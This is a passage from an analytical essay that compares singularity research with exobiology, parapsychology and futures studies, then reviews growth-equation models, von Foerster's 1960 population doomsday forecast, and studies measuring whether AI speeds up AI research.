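| Does independent evidence agree? | No, and the teams that reanalysed the data have reached no consensus | Do outside teams and rival laboratories find the same thing? |

*Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It analyzed the new mid-infrared data together with the telescope's earlier near-infrared observations, which the original analysis had left out.

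The original team, Martin Binet, Nikku Madhusudhan and two others, replied with a new analysis. Cowing (2026) reproduces its summary in *A Homogeneous Survey Of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra Of 10 Exoplanets*. They reasoned that if the instrument had produced the features, similar features should turn up on planets of all kinds. They analysed ten planets in the same way, searching each for more than 150 gases, and found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two similar planets but not on the other seven. This is decent evidence against an instrumental fault, though someone outside the team should repeat the analysis. The team also claims less than it did in 2025, because it no longer says which molecules it is seeing and leaves open whether the cause is biological.

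In May 2026, *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common* (2026) described a biological signal on K2-18b as neither ruled out nor established. Astronomers still disagree, but it is clear which of the five questions they disagree about and what observation would help. Singularity researchers have nothing comparable when they argue over whether an intelligence explosion has started.

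### Parapsychology's laboratories

Parapsychologists had a laboratory and a statistical method decades before exobiology had a name. In the early 1930s the botanist-turned-psychologist J. B. Rhine began testing people at Duke University with packs of 25 cards, each bearing one of five symbols. Random guessing gets five right per pack on average. In Rhine's most famous series, a student named Hubert Pearce sat in the library and wrote down guesses while an assistant in another building turned over the cards. Pearce got 558 of 1,850 guesses right, compared with about 370 expected by chance.

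Critics at first attacked Rhine's statistics. In 1937 Burton Camp, the president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, said that the statistical analysis was essentially valid and that any fair attack would have to be on other grounds. The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel later argued that Pearce could have slipped out of the library and looked at the cards, because nobody had watched him there. Hansel had no proof that this happened, but a result so far beyond chance shows only that something other than chance produced it, and that could have been cheating.

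The field also organised itself well. The *Journal of Parapsychology* began publication in 1937, and a professional body, the Parapsychological Association, followed in 1957. In December 1969 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) admitted the association as an affiliate, after the anthropologist Margaret Mead argued that scientists had often investigated things the establishment did not believe in. Ten years later the physicist John Wheeler urged the AAAS to expel it. The AAAS kept the affiliation, but this did not lead its members to believe in telepathy.

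From the 1970s the main experiment was the ganzfeld, German for "whole field". A volunteer relaxes under red light with halved table-tennis balls over the eyes and a steady hiss in the headphones. In another room, a "sender" concentrates on a picture or film clip. The volunteer then sees four pictures or clips and picks the one that best matches whatever came to mind. Guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time.

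In 1985 the parapsychologist Charles Honorton reviewed 28 ganzfeld studies and reported that 12 had statistically significant results, when chance would produce one or two. The psychologist Ray Hyman found flaws in many of them. In some, the volunteer chose from the same prints that the sender had handled, and might have noticed a fingerprint or a crease. Despite their disagreement, the two published a joint statement in 1986 on how to run better experiments. Honorton's laboratory, which had already automated the procedure, recorded 106 hits in 329 sessions, or 32 per cent.

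Others could not reliably get the same result. In 1999 Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman combined 30 newer studies from seven laboratories and found no significant effect. Parapsychologists answered that some of these studies had departed from the standard procedure. They asked raters who did not know the results to score how standard each study was, and the more standard studies did better. The analysis was reasonable, but they thought of it after the failure, so it needed a fresh test. Later reviews by supporters again found hit rates above 30 per cent, and sceptics again pointed to weak studies and unpublished failures. After decades of dispute, neither side could tell a doubtful colleague how to produce the effect reliably.

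### Bem's paper

In 2011 one of psychology's leading journals published a parapsychology paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem. *Feeling the Future* reported nine experiments with more than a thousand participants, and eight of the nine had significant results. Bem had reversed the order of events in standard experiments. In one, a hundred students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after each guess. They found the erotic pictures 53.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In another, students saw a list of words, wrote down all they could remember and then practised a random selection of them. They had remembered more of the words they later practised than of the others.

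Psychologists could easily repeat these experiments, which needed only a computer and some students. Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French ran the word experiment three times, with 150 people in all, and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem's work did not print straight replications, so it declined to consider their paper. It did publish a larger set by Jeff Galak and colleagues, who tested 3,289 people in seven experiments and found an average effect close to zero.

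In the most careful attempt at the curtain experiment, Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues asked believers and sceptics to agree on the design beforehand. Ten laboratories then collected 37,836 guesses, and the results, published in 2023, showed that participants were right 49.89 per cent of the time.

Bem's paper disturbed even people who were sure it was wrong, because he had used methods that most psychologists accepted in 2011. If those methods could make it seem that people sense the future, they could make anything seem true. That same year, Joseph Simmons and colleagues showed by simulation that a researcher who takes a few common liberties, such as adding participants until the result looks good, can find a significant effect more than half the time when none exists. Many psychologists now register their plans before they collect data.

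Some parapsychologists used an early form of preregistration. From 1976 to 1992, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* let researchers submit a study design for approval before the results were known. Wiseman and colleagues later found that about 8 per cent of the statistical tests in the pre-approved studies were significant, against about 28 per cent in the journal's other papers. Approving designs in advance seems to have removed most of the effect.

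This is the main reason good methods did not win parapsychology acceptance. They can lead to a discovery only if there is something to discover, and the results kept suggesting that there was not. Parapsychologists made matters worse by defining telepathy as whatever remains after the experimenter has excluded luck, cheating and every ordinary channel of information, so an unnoticed flaw looks exactly like a success. They also had no theory to predict what should make the effect stronger or weaker, so they could learn little from a failure. Prejudice played some part, since telepathy conflicts with what physicists know and scientists ask for better evidence of such things, but psychologists who disliked Bem's conclusion still ran the experiments.

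### Futures studies and its untestable claims

Practitioners of futures studies have never had to face a result like 49.89 per cent, because they mostly avoid claims that could produce one. The political scientist Ossip Flechtheim coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s for a proposed science of the future. The World Future Society began in 1966, followed by the journals *Futures* in 1968 and *Technological Forecasting* in 1969. The University of Houston has taught a master's degree in the subject since the 1970s, and students can also take courses in Hawaii, in Turku, Finland, and at Tamkang University in Taiwan.

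Futures studies has offered degrees for decades, though its members have always disagreed about what kind of inquiry it is. The French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel disliked the name "futurology" because it suggested that people could have scientific knowledge of the future, and in 1964 he called the activity an art of conjecture. The sociologist Wendell Bell argued in the 1990s that it had become a field of inquiry with its own assumptions and methods. Ziauddin Sardar, a former editor of *Futures*, disagreed in 2010. He proudly called it "un-disciplinary", a systematic form of inquiry that should not aim to become a discipline.

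People in futures studies sometimes handle claims they can't yet test by writing several scenarios, without choosing between them, and asking how a plan would fare in each. The political scientist Jim Dator, who led the teaching in Hawaii, sorted stories about the future into continued growth, collapse, a disciplined society that lives within limits, and transformation, which would include a singularity. Scenarios are useful for planning. Planners at the oil company Shell had described a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973, and the company's managers were less surprised than most. But a set of scenarios that includes both growth and collapse is hard to prove wrong, so it has little content by Popper's standard.

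The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, produces estimates from a group of experts. They answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from dominating the group. The answers tend to converge, but experts can agree on a wrong date. Checking past AI forecasts against what happened would show how accurate they have been.

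Bell made a more useful distinction for singularity research. A prediction is "presumptively true" if the reasons for it hold up under criticism, which people can judge before its date. It is "terminally true" if the predicted event happens, which they can only find out afterwards. A sound prediction may fail to come true because people acted on it. If an engineer warns that a bridge will fall within a year and the city repairs it, the bridge stays up even though the warning was sound. A prediction that uncontrolled AI will cause a disaster may likewise prompt the precautions that prevent it. Forecasters can also use this argument to excuse predictions that were simply wrong, so they should have to show evidence of the danger and of the precautions that averted it, as the engineer can with the cracks and the repairs.

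Scholars in futures studies discuss the singularity, but the field has not taken over the study of it. Goode (2019), in *Singularity*, a chapter of a reference work on the field's critical terms, outlines the basis for claims about the singularity and traces them to very old ways of thinking. Goode describes the hypothesis as predicting an "inevitable tipping point". Most futurists would reject the inevitability, since they insist that several futures are possible.

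Futures studies survived because governments and companies wanted help with planning, and because its members promised less than Flechtheim had. But this lowered its scientific standing, and few economists or engineers feel obliged to read the journal *Futures* before making their own forecasts.

### Which field singularity research resembles

Exobiology is the closest match, and singularity research is roughly where exobiology was when Simpson complained about it. No one has observed its central object, its supporters are enthusiastic and partly motivated by science fiction, and researchers can study neighbouring questions now. Measuring how much AI shortens a research task is a little like Miller's spark experiment, which showed that one step necessary for life was easier than people had thought. Miller did not make life, but his result was useful whether or not life exists on Mars.

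The comparison with exobiology fails in several ways. Exobiologists had one certain example of life, on Earth, and could ask what had made it possible, but nobody has an example of an intelligence explosion. Life on K2-18b, if there is any, also exists independently of what astronomers say about it, whereas AI researchers are building the thing whose arrival they are trying to predict, and can hurry or delay it. In that respect their work is closer to futures studies, and Bell's example of the bridge is a better guide to their forecasts than astronomical observation is.

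They also have a different kind of patron. NASA gained from public excitement about life in space, much as AI companies gain from excitement about superintelligence. But Stevenson and colleagues could download the K2-18b data and show within months that the result depended on an arbitrary choice. A company that reports how far AI has accelerated its own research usually keeps the records private, so outsiders can't regroup them to check whether the result depends on a similar choice.

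Singularity studies differs from parapsychology, the comparison critics would choose, in that AI systems exist and do things that people can notice without statistics. An intelligence explosion would also be a very large and growing effect, so people would not still be arguing about it after fifty years, as they are about whether the true hit rate in ganzfeld telepathy experiments is 25 per cent, the rate expected by chance, or 32 per cent. The danger is that, in the early stages, a researcher might find a laboratory moving 10 per cent faster than hiring and new chips can explain and attribute the difference to self-improvement, much as parapsychologists attribute above-chance scores to telepathy. The claim would be more convincing if the researcher predicted what would increase the difference, such as giving AI systems a larger share of the experiments, and another laboratory then tried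 it and saw the increase.

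## Whether a singularity hypothesis can be tested against growth data

Anyone who predicts that growth will accelerate further needs a rule for how fast. Many singularity hypotheses contain such a rule, because the claim that progress feeds on itself can be written directly as an equation. Researchers can then compare the equation with records of past growth. In 1960, three researchers used such an equation to calculate a specific date, Friday 13 November 2026.

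### The growth equation

The simplest version is

dx/dt = k x^(1+e)

where

- x is the quantity that grows, such as world population, economic output or the efficiency of AI software
- t is time, and dx/dt is the amount x gains per unit of time
- k sets the starting pace, so that if x is 1 and k is 0.05 a year, x grows at 5 per cent a year
- e is the strength of the feedback, or how much the growth rate changes as x gets larger.

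Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k x^e. If e is zero, the growth rate never changes and x grows exponentially. If e is below zero, growth slows as x gets larger. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises with x, and x becomes infinite at a definite time:

t* = 1/(e k x0^e)

Here x0 is the starting value of x. This is a finite-time singularity, and mathematicians call the curve leading to it hyperbolic. It happens because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. With x0 = 1, k = 0.05 and e = 0.5, the first three doublings take 11.7, 8.3 and 5.9 years, and infinitely many fit into 40 years. With e = 0.1 the singularity comes in year 200, and with e = 0 it never comes.

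The table shows x for these cases and two others. In the last column, x follows an S-curve. It grows at almost 5 per cent at first and slows as it approaches a ceiling of 100.

| Year | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.64 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 12 | 148 | 1,024 | Infinite in year 40 | 60 |

After ten years, the three curves are still within 2 per cent of each other, although one becomes infinite in year 200, one keeps growing but never becomes infinite, and one levels off at 100. Few historical measurements are that accurate, so a researcher with ten years of data could not tell which curve to expect.

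Waiting for more data helps only if x changes a lot in the meantime. With e = 0.1, the growth rate rises from 5 to 7.9 per cent once x has grown a hundredfold. World population took thousands of years to grow that much, but the efficiency of software would do so in a little over four years if it tripled each year. AI could therefore supply informative data quickly, if researchers can separate the effect of the feedback from everything else that changed in those years.

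### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, applied this equation to the human population. In most species, crowding slows population growth because animals compete for food and space. They argued that humans might be different because they communicate, so a larger population could cooperate better against nature, improve its living conditions and grow faster.

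They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent 0.99 corresponds to an e of about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost proportional to population. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent, which is small for figures that go back to the Roman Empire.

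At t = 2026.87, the denominator is zero and the predicted population is infinite. That date is 13 November 2026, but the exact day was partly a joke, since the calculation had a margin of 5.5 years either way. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that von Foerster supposedly chose his birthday. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, he did not believe that the population would become infinite. He wanted people to discuss population control, and the article proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to a little over two children.

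The three were nevertheless confident in their curve. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the figures available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own position seemed better still, because doomsday lay only 4 per cent beyond their last data point in years, but they were extrapolating the population from under 3 billion to infinity.

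| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years the population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a letter titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. The population then fell below the prediction, and on 13 November 2026 it was a little over 8 billion.

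The formula required the population growth rate to keep rising, to 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The actual rate peaked at just over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had dropped to about 1.3 per cent by 2000. Someone watching the growth rate could have seen by about 1980 that the feedback had reversed, some fifteen years before total population fell below the curve. An AI capability score could likewise stay on a hyperbolic curve for some time after the process behind it had begun to slow.

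The equation stopped fitting the population data because people chose to have fewer children. The average woman had about five in the early 1960s and about 2.3 in 2020. As countries grew richer, fewer children died, more girls went to school and contraception became easier to get. The equation had no term for any of this. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, attributes the failure to the equation's lack of a resource limit, and a second post, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, gets a reasonable fit by adding one. But a model with such a limit will fit almost any slowdown, whatever caused it, and food supply per person rose over the same decades.

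The failure refutes the claim that population would keep following the formula, and it shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data and still predict the next sixty badly. Population may still have grown hyperbolically in the past. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that, over the past million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's explanation was that more people have more ideas, which improve technology, which then supports more people.

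That loop broke at one link, when greater wealth stopped leading to larger families. An intelligence explosion would replace this link, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, and their number does not depend on how many children people choose to have. The failure of von Foerster's prediction is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Still, anyone who proposes one has reason to examine each link separately, because a good overall fit does not show which link is about to fail.

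### Hyperbolas in Big History

Big History treats everything from the Big Bang to the present as a single story, and some researchers in the field have found hyperbolic curves in much longer records than von Foerster's. *Fresh Look at the Global History* (Harper, 2020) reviews a large collection of their work edited by Andrey Korotayev and David LePoire. The data are often lists of milestones, such as the first cells, farming and the printing press, with shrinking gaps between them.

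Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to two such lists and got singularities in 2029 and 2027, close to von Foerster's date. He interprets the date as a turning point after which the pace of change starts to slow, as population growth already has, and doesn't expect anything to become infinite. This is the S-curve sense of "singularity" from Sandberg's list. It reverses the usual prediction, so if technical change were still speeding up in the 2040s, that would count against Korotayev and in favour of Kurzweil.

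The milestones are the weak part of this work because an author decides what counts as one, and people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A historian listing milestones in 1900 would probably have included several inventions from the 1880s that nobody would include today, and would have found the milestones clustering towards 1900. Population estimates are uncertain too, but the thing being counted stays the same.

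Contributors to the volume disagree about which curve fits history. According to Harper, Graeme Snooks finds that the historical trend is exponential. Another contributor sees a series of S-curves inside a larger one, and Sergey Dobrolyubov calculates a singularity in the year 3930. Theodore Modis considers forecasting a singularity "pure speculation". Harper welcomes the variety because every model is incomplete and different models can reveal different consequences. That is a good reason to explore several models, but the exercise has so far failed as a test of the hypothesis, since authors can use much the same history to predict a singularity in 2027, in 3930 or not at all.

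### Modis, Kurzweil and the next S-curve

Modis's case for S-curves, which he made against Kurzweil in the 2013 volume, comes from ecology. When rabbits first arrive on an island, each pair has room to breed, so growth is nearly exponential. Later they compete for the remaining grass, and the population levels off. The growth rate is proportional to the number of rabbits and to the fraction of room left, which gives the equation dx/dt = k x (1 − x/M), where x is the population and M is its ceiling. Modis thinks technologies fill their niches in the same way.

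Kurzweil usually answers that when one technology levels off, another takes over. Computers used electromechanical relays, then vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. Each followed its own S-curve, and together they kept the price of computing falling exponentially. He accepts that physics sets a final limit but thinks it is very far away. He also rejects a literal infinity, and Ord quotes him as saying it is "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

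Modis and Kurzweil agree that there is a ceiling but disagree about where it is. Modis has good reason to expect a slowdown but cannot date it from the early part of the curve. Kurzweil explains past computing well, but he cannot guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time. An engineer can sometimes calculate a ceiling directly instead. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no improvement to the software can more than double its speed on that chip.

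### Nordhaus's tests of the economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in economic statistics. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021, examines the idea that cheap computing will make the whole economy grow ever faster.

The result depends on how well computers can replace other inputs. Suppose a restaurant can automate its bookkeeping but not its cooking. However cheap software becomes, the number of meals still depends on the cooks, and their wages become a growing share of the restaurant's costs. If machines can also cook, the owner can keep adding machines as they get cheaper, and the supply of cooks no longer limits output. Economists say the elasticity of substitution is high when one input can easily replace another. When it is high across the economy, growth can accelerate without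 limit.

Nordhaus reasoned that an economy approaching a singularity would show signs of it well in advance. For example, productivity growth would speed up, and a rising share of national income would go to the owners of capital. He ran seven tests of this kind, mainly on American data, and five went against an approaching singularity. The other two supported it, since capital's share of income had risen and information technology made up a growing part of all capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near, and that even if those two trends continued, they would take many decades to produce one.

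Nordhaus's tests are among the best in the literature because he worked out from a model which observations would count for and against the hypothesis. However, his data predate the current generation of AI, and national statistics are slow to reflect change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at the work that makes up most of the economy. It cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. A repeat of Nordhaus's tests could therefore be negative even while software inside AI laboratories was improving at a rising pace.

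### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad attacks the growth assumptions more directly. In the 2024 *Philosophical Studies* version of his paper, he grants that machines may approach human intelligence but denies that anyone has shown that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater. To show how strong the claim can be, he cites a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

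He first argues that the burden of proof lies with defenders of the hypothesis, because a claim of such extraordinary growth requires extraordinary evidence. A defender can answer that long-run growth has accelerated before, as Kremer found, so the hypothesis need not start with a tiny probability. But past acceleration gives little support to growth as fast as Bostrom describes.

Thorstad's best evidence is that research has become less productive. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept pace with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry used far more money and staff to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

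A supporter of the hypothesis can use the same example. Chip-makers kept up exponential progress despite falling productivity because their research effort grew fast enough, and AI might increase effort far more cheaply than hiring does. Thorstad responds that new ideas get harder to find whoever is looking, and that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. Both points are correct, but neither argument includes the numbers needed to tell which matters more.

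His next two objections concern limits. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Progress in chips is also constrained, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and new factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect an explosion to stop, but they don't show that it would stop early, and making AI research ten times faster would be a drastic change. Ord argues that a hyperbolic model can be useful without reaching infinity, if it fits a large range of capabilities before some limit takes over.

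Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Researchers found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

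The comparison with chess depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which, as Ord points out, is logarithmic. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by nearly 80 per cent a year. Neither scale is obviously the right one. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it equally weakens any claim that intelligence will double every few months, since a different scale could turn that doubling into linear progress.

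Thorstad also examines Chalmers's argument that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over the average person let him design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and he is right that one early case is not evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing yet unable to design a computer.

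Thorstad's case is strong against growth that continues for many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against a shorter burst in which AI research makes several years of progress in a single year.

### Returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to supply the missing numbers in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. The model they used comes from the economics of innovation and leads back to the growth equation:

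1. Software quality, A, improves at a rate proportional to E^λ × A^(1−β). E is research effort. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below 1 because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.
2. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. E is therefore proportional to A.
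3. Putting A in place of E makes the rate of improvement proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the growth equation, with e equal to λ − β.

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it. Eth and Davidson express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles.

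Suppose the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. The second requires twice as much work. If r is 1.2, the AI workforce is by then about 2.3 times as large and finishes in 10.4 months. If r is 0.8, the workforce is only 1.74 times as large and takes 13.8 months. A fairly small difference in r therefore determines whether growth explodes or gradually slows down.

Eth and Davidson estimated r from the history of several kinds of software and thought it more likely than not to be above 1. In later work Davidson used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. That range covers everything from progress that soon slows down to extremely rapid acceleration, so the evidence is compatible with almost any outcome. Nobody kept good records of how many people worked on each problem. In most of the data, researchers also had more computing power every year, so some of the progress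 credited to them may have come from the extra computing power.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how far such an explosion would go before improvements ran out. It puts the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one at about 60 per cent. Davidson's post about the paper puts the chance of more than ten years in one at only about 20 per cent. These estimates are judgements informed by a model, and they assume that AI has fully automated the research. The progress they describe is far more modest than the growth Thorstad disputes, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

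Critics think researchers can learn little more from historical data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence of increasing returns, and argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified. It recommends targeted experiments. For example, a laboratory could give some teams more AI labour and others more computing power, and compare their progress. This would separate the effects of two causes that have nearly always increased together.

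Eth and Davidson's model also leaves out the growth in intelligence that Good described. In the model, A measures how efficiently software runs, so a higher A means more researchers of the same quality. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. A rigorous model of that would need a scale for intelligence, which researchers still lack.

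### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues published a more complete calculation in September 2026. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model it can if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the return to research, which they estimate at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
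- the effect of better software on AI capability, which they estimate at 6.5 when they measure capability with an index that combines many benchmarks
- the effect of higher capability on research productivity, which is the hardest to measure.

With the first two values fixed, the loop can sustain itself only if the third is at least 1/6.5, meaning that one extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues used reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

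The conclusion depends heavily on the first number. One study they list estimates that AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. Another study estimates that efficiency in one part of training grows only 2.5 times a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. Research inputs may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this made total inputs rise much faster, the return to research would be lower. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough, and these alternatives show that it cannot yet establish with confidence whether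 the loop is above or below the threshold.

Another paper from the same month, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), shows how long acceleration can take even above the threshold. If λ exceeds β by 0.39, software must double about 8.5 times, a roughly 370-fold improvement, before its growth rate is ten times higher. That may be feasible, since Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. But that improvement took people seven years and rapidly growing resources, and nobody knows how much more is possible.

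A loop above the threshold can also drop below it. Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that each use half of its computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's computing use to almost nothing, the system becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of research than others. During a spurt, growth data would look like the beginning of an explosion.

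### How long each generation takes

All these models treat feedback as continuous, so that any improvement immediately speeds up the next. But developers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that any minimum generation time, such as the six-month safety check considered earlier, rules out a finite-time singularity. Only finitely many generations fit into a given period, and each adds a finite amount.

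Generation times therefore have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. If they shrink only from a year to half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times close to zero, because training runs and experiments take some minimum time.

He thinks it more plausible that growth will be faster than exponential only while AI is taking over the research and generation times are falling from human to machine speed. Growth would then settle into a very fast exponential and finally level off as the software nears its limits. This would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense but not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would not be enough to conclude that a singularity was coming, because a curve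 with those growth rates can continue for ever without becoming infinite.

Even if a measure did reach infinity, that might mean little. When an AI system stops making mistakes, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, though its accuracy may have risen only from 99.9 to 100 per cent on one set of tasks. A singularity hypothesis therefore has to name a measure on which very high values would amount to a break in history.

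Ord concludes that returns over a limited period cannot show whether a process will explode, because the equation may change later. Growth data can still test narrower claims, such as whether the growth rate is rising now and whether each generation takes less time than the last. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a November survey of self-improving AI, adds that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next. It recommends studying gains, time and resources together, along with whether progress in AI research carries over to other kinds of work.

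Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times. If a company published how long each of its last five generations took, what each cost and how much it gained, outsiders could check whether the intervals were shrinking and whether larger budgets alone could explain it.

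## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

The intelligence explosion Good described would have an early stage that researchers can look for now. Before AI systems can design better successors at a rising pace, they must make AI research faster than it would have been without them. Finding no such effect in capable systems would count heavily against the hypothesis. A measured speedup would be weaker evidence for it, because faster chips also sped up research for decades without setting off an explosion.

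### Faster tasks, faster programmes and feedback

Suppose a team needs 100 days to develop a new AI system, 50 for writing code and 50 for running experiments. An AI assistant makes the coding ten times faster but doesn't speed up the experiments. Coding now takes 5 days and the whole project takes 55, so the project is only about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers who timed only the coding would correctly report a tenfold speedup, but that figure would greatly overstate how much the assistant sped up the whole project.

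Now suppose the finished system makes coding ten times faster again. The next project takes 50.5 days, an improvement of about 9 per cent. The first gain contributed to the second, but the second is small because experiments now take up almost all the time. Gains keep compounding only if each new system shortens whatever is still slowing the work, for example by designing experiments that need fewer runs.

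### METR's trial with experienced developers

The best-known measurement of time saved on single tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. In a trial published in July 2025, sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes, on open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. If the developers had chosen, they might have saved AI for the easy tasks, which would have made it look more useful than it was.

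Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

The sample was small, and the margin of error ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers also knew their code so well that they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Inexperience with the tools may have played a part. But Joel Becker of METR watched many of the screen recordings and saw generally reasonable prompting, sometimes better than his own, according to AI Engineer, which organises conferences for developers.

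The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so its results don't show how much the agents of late 2026 speed up work. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more now. Even after doing the work, they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so any figure based on how fast researchers feel needs an independent check.

METR could not simply repeat the trial with newer tools. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, developers had become too attached to AI for a randomised trial to be possible. The people still willing to work without it would probably be those it helps least, which would bias a new trial towards a small effect. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers put their own speed-up at about twofold on average, but the trial had called this kind of evidence into question. A laboratory could run a randomised trial without asking anyone to give up AI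 altogether by giving each new model to randomly chosen staff a few weeks before everyone else.

### Code counts, surveys and an automation index

Companies can count output more easily than they can run trials. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic treated this as movement towards recursive self-improvement, but added that it was "not there yet".

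Kwa estimated how much more research might come from eight times as much code. The simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and sets their output equal to the square root of the code they write multiplied by the square root of their other work. If the other work stays the same, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

If instead every experiment needed a fixed amount of code, as in the 100-day project, code output could at most have doubled, because even a researcher who could code instantly would have time for only twice as many experiments. An eightfold increase therefore means either that code that is quick to write can partly replace other work or that much of the new code is worth little.

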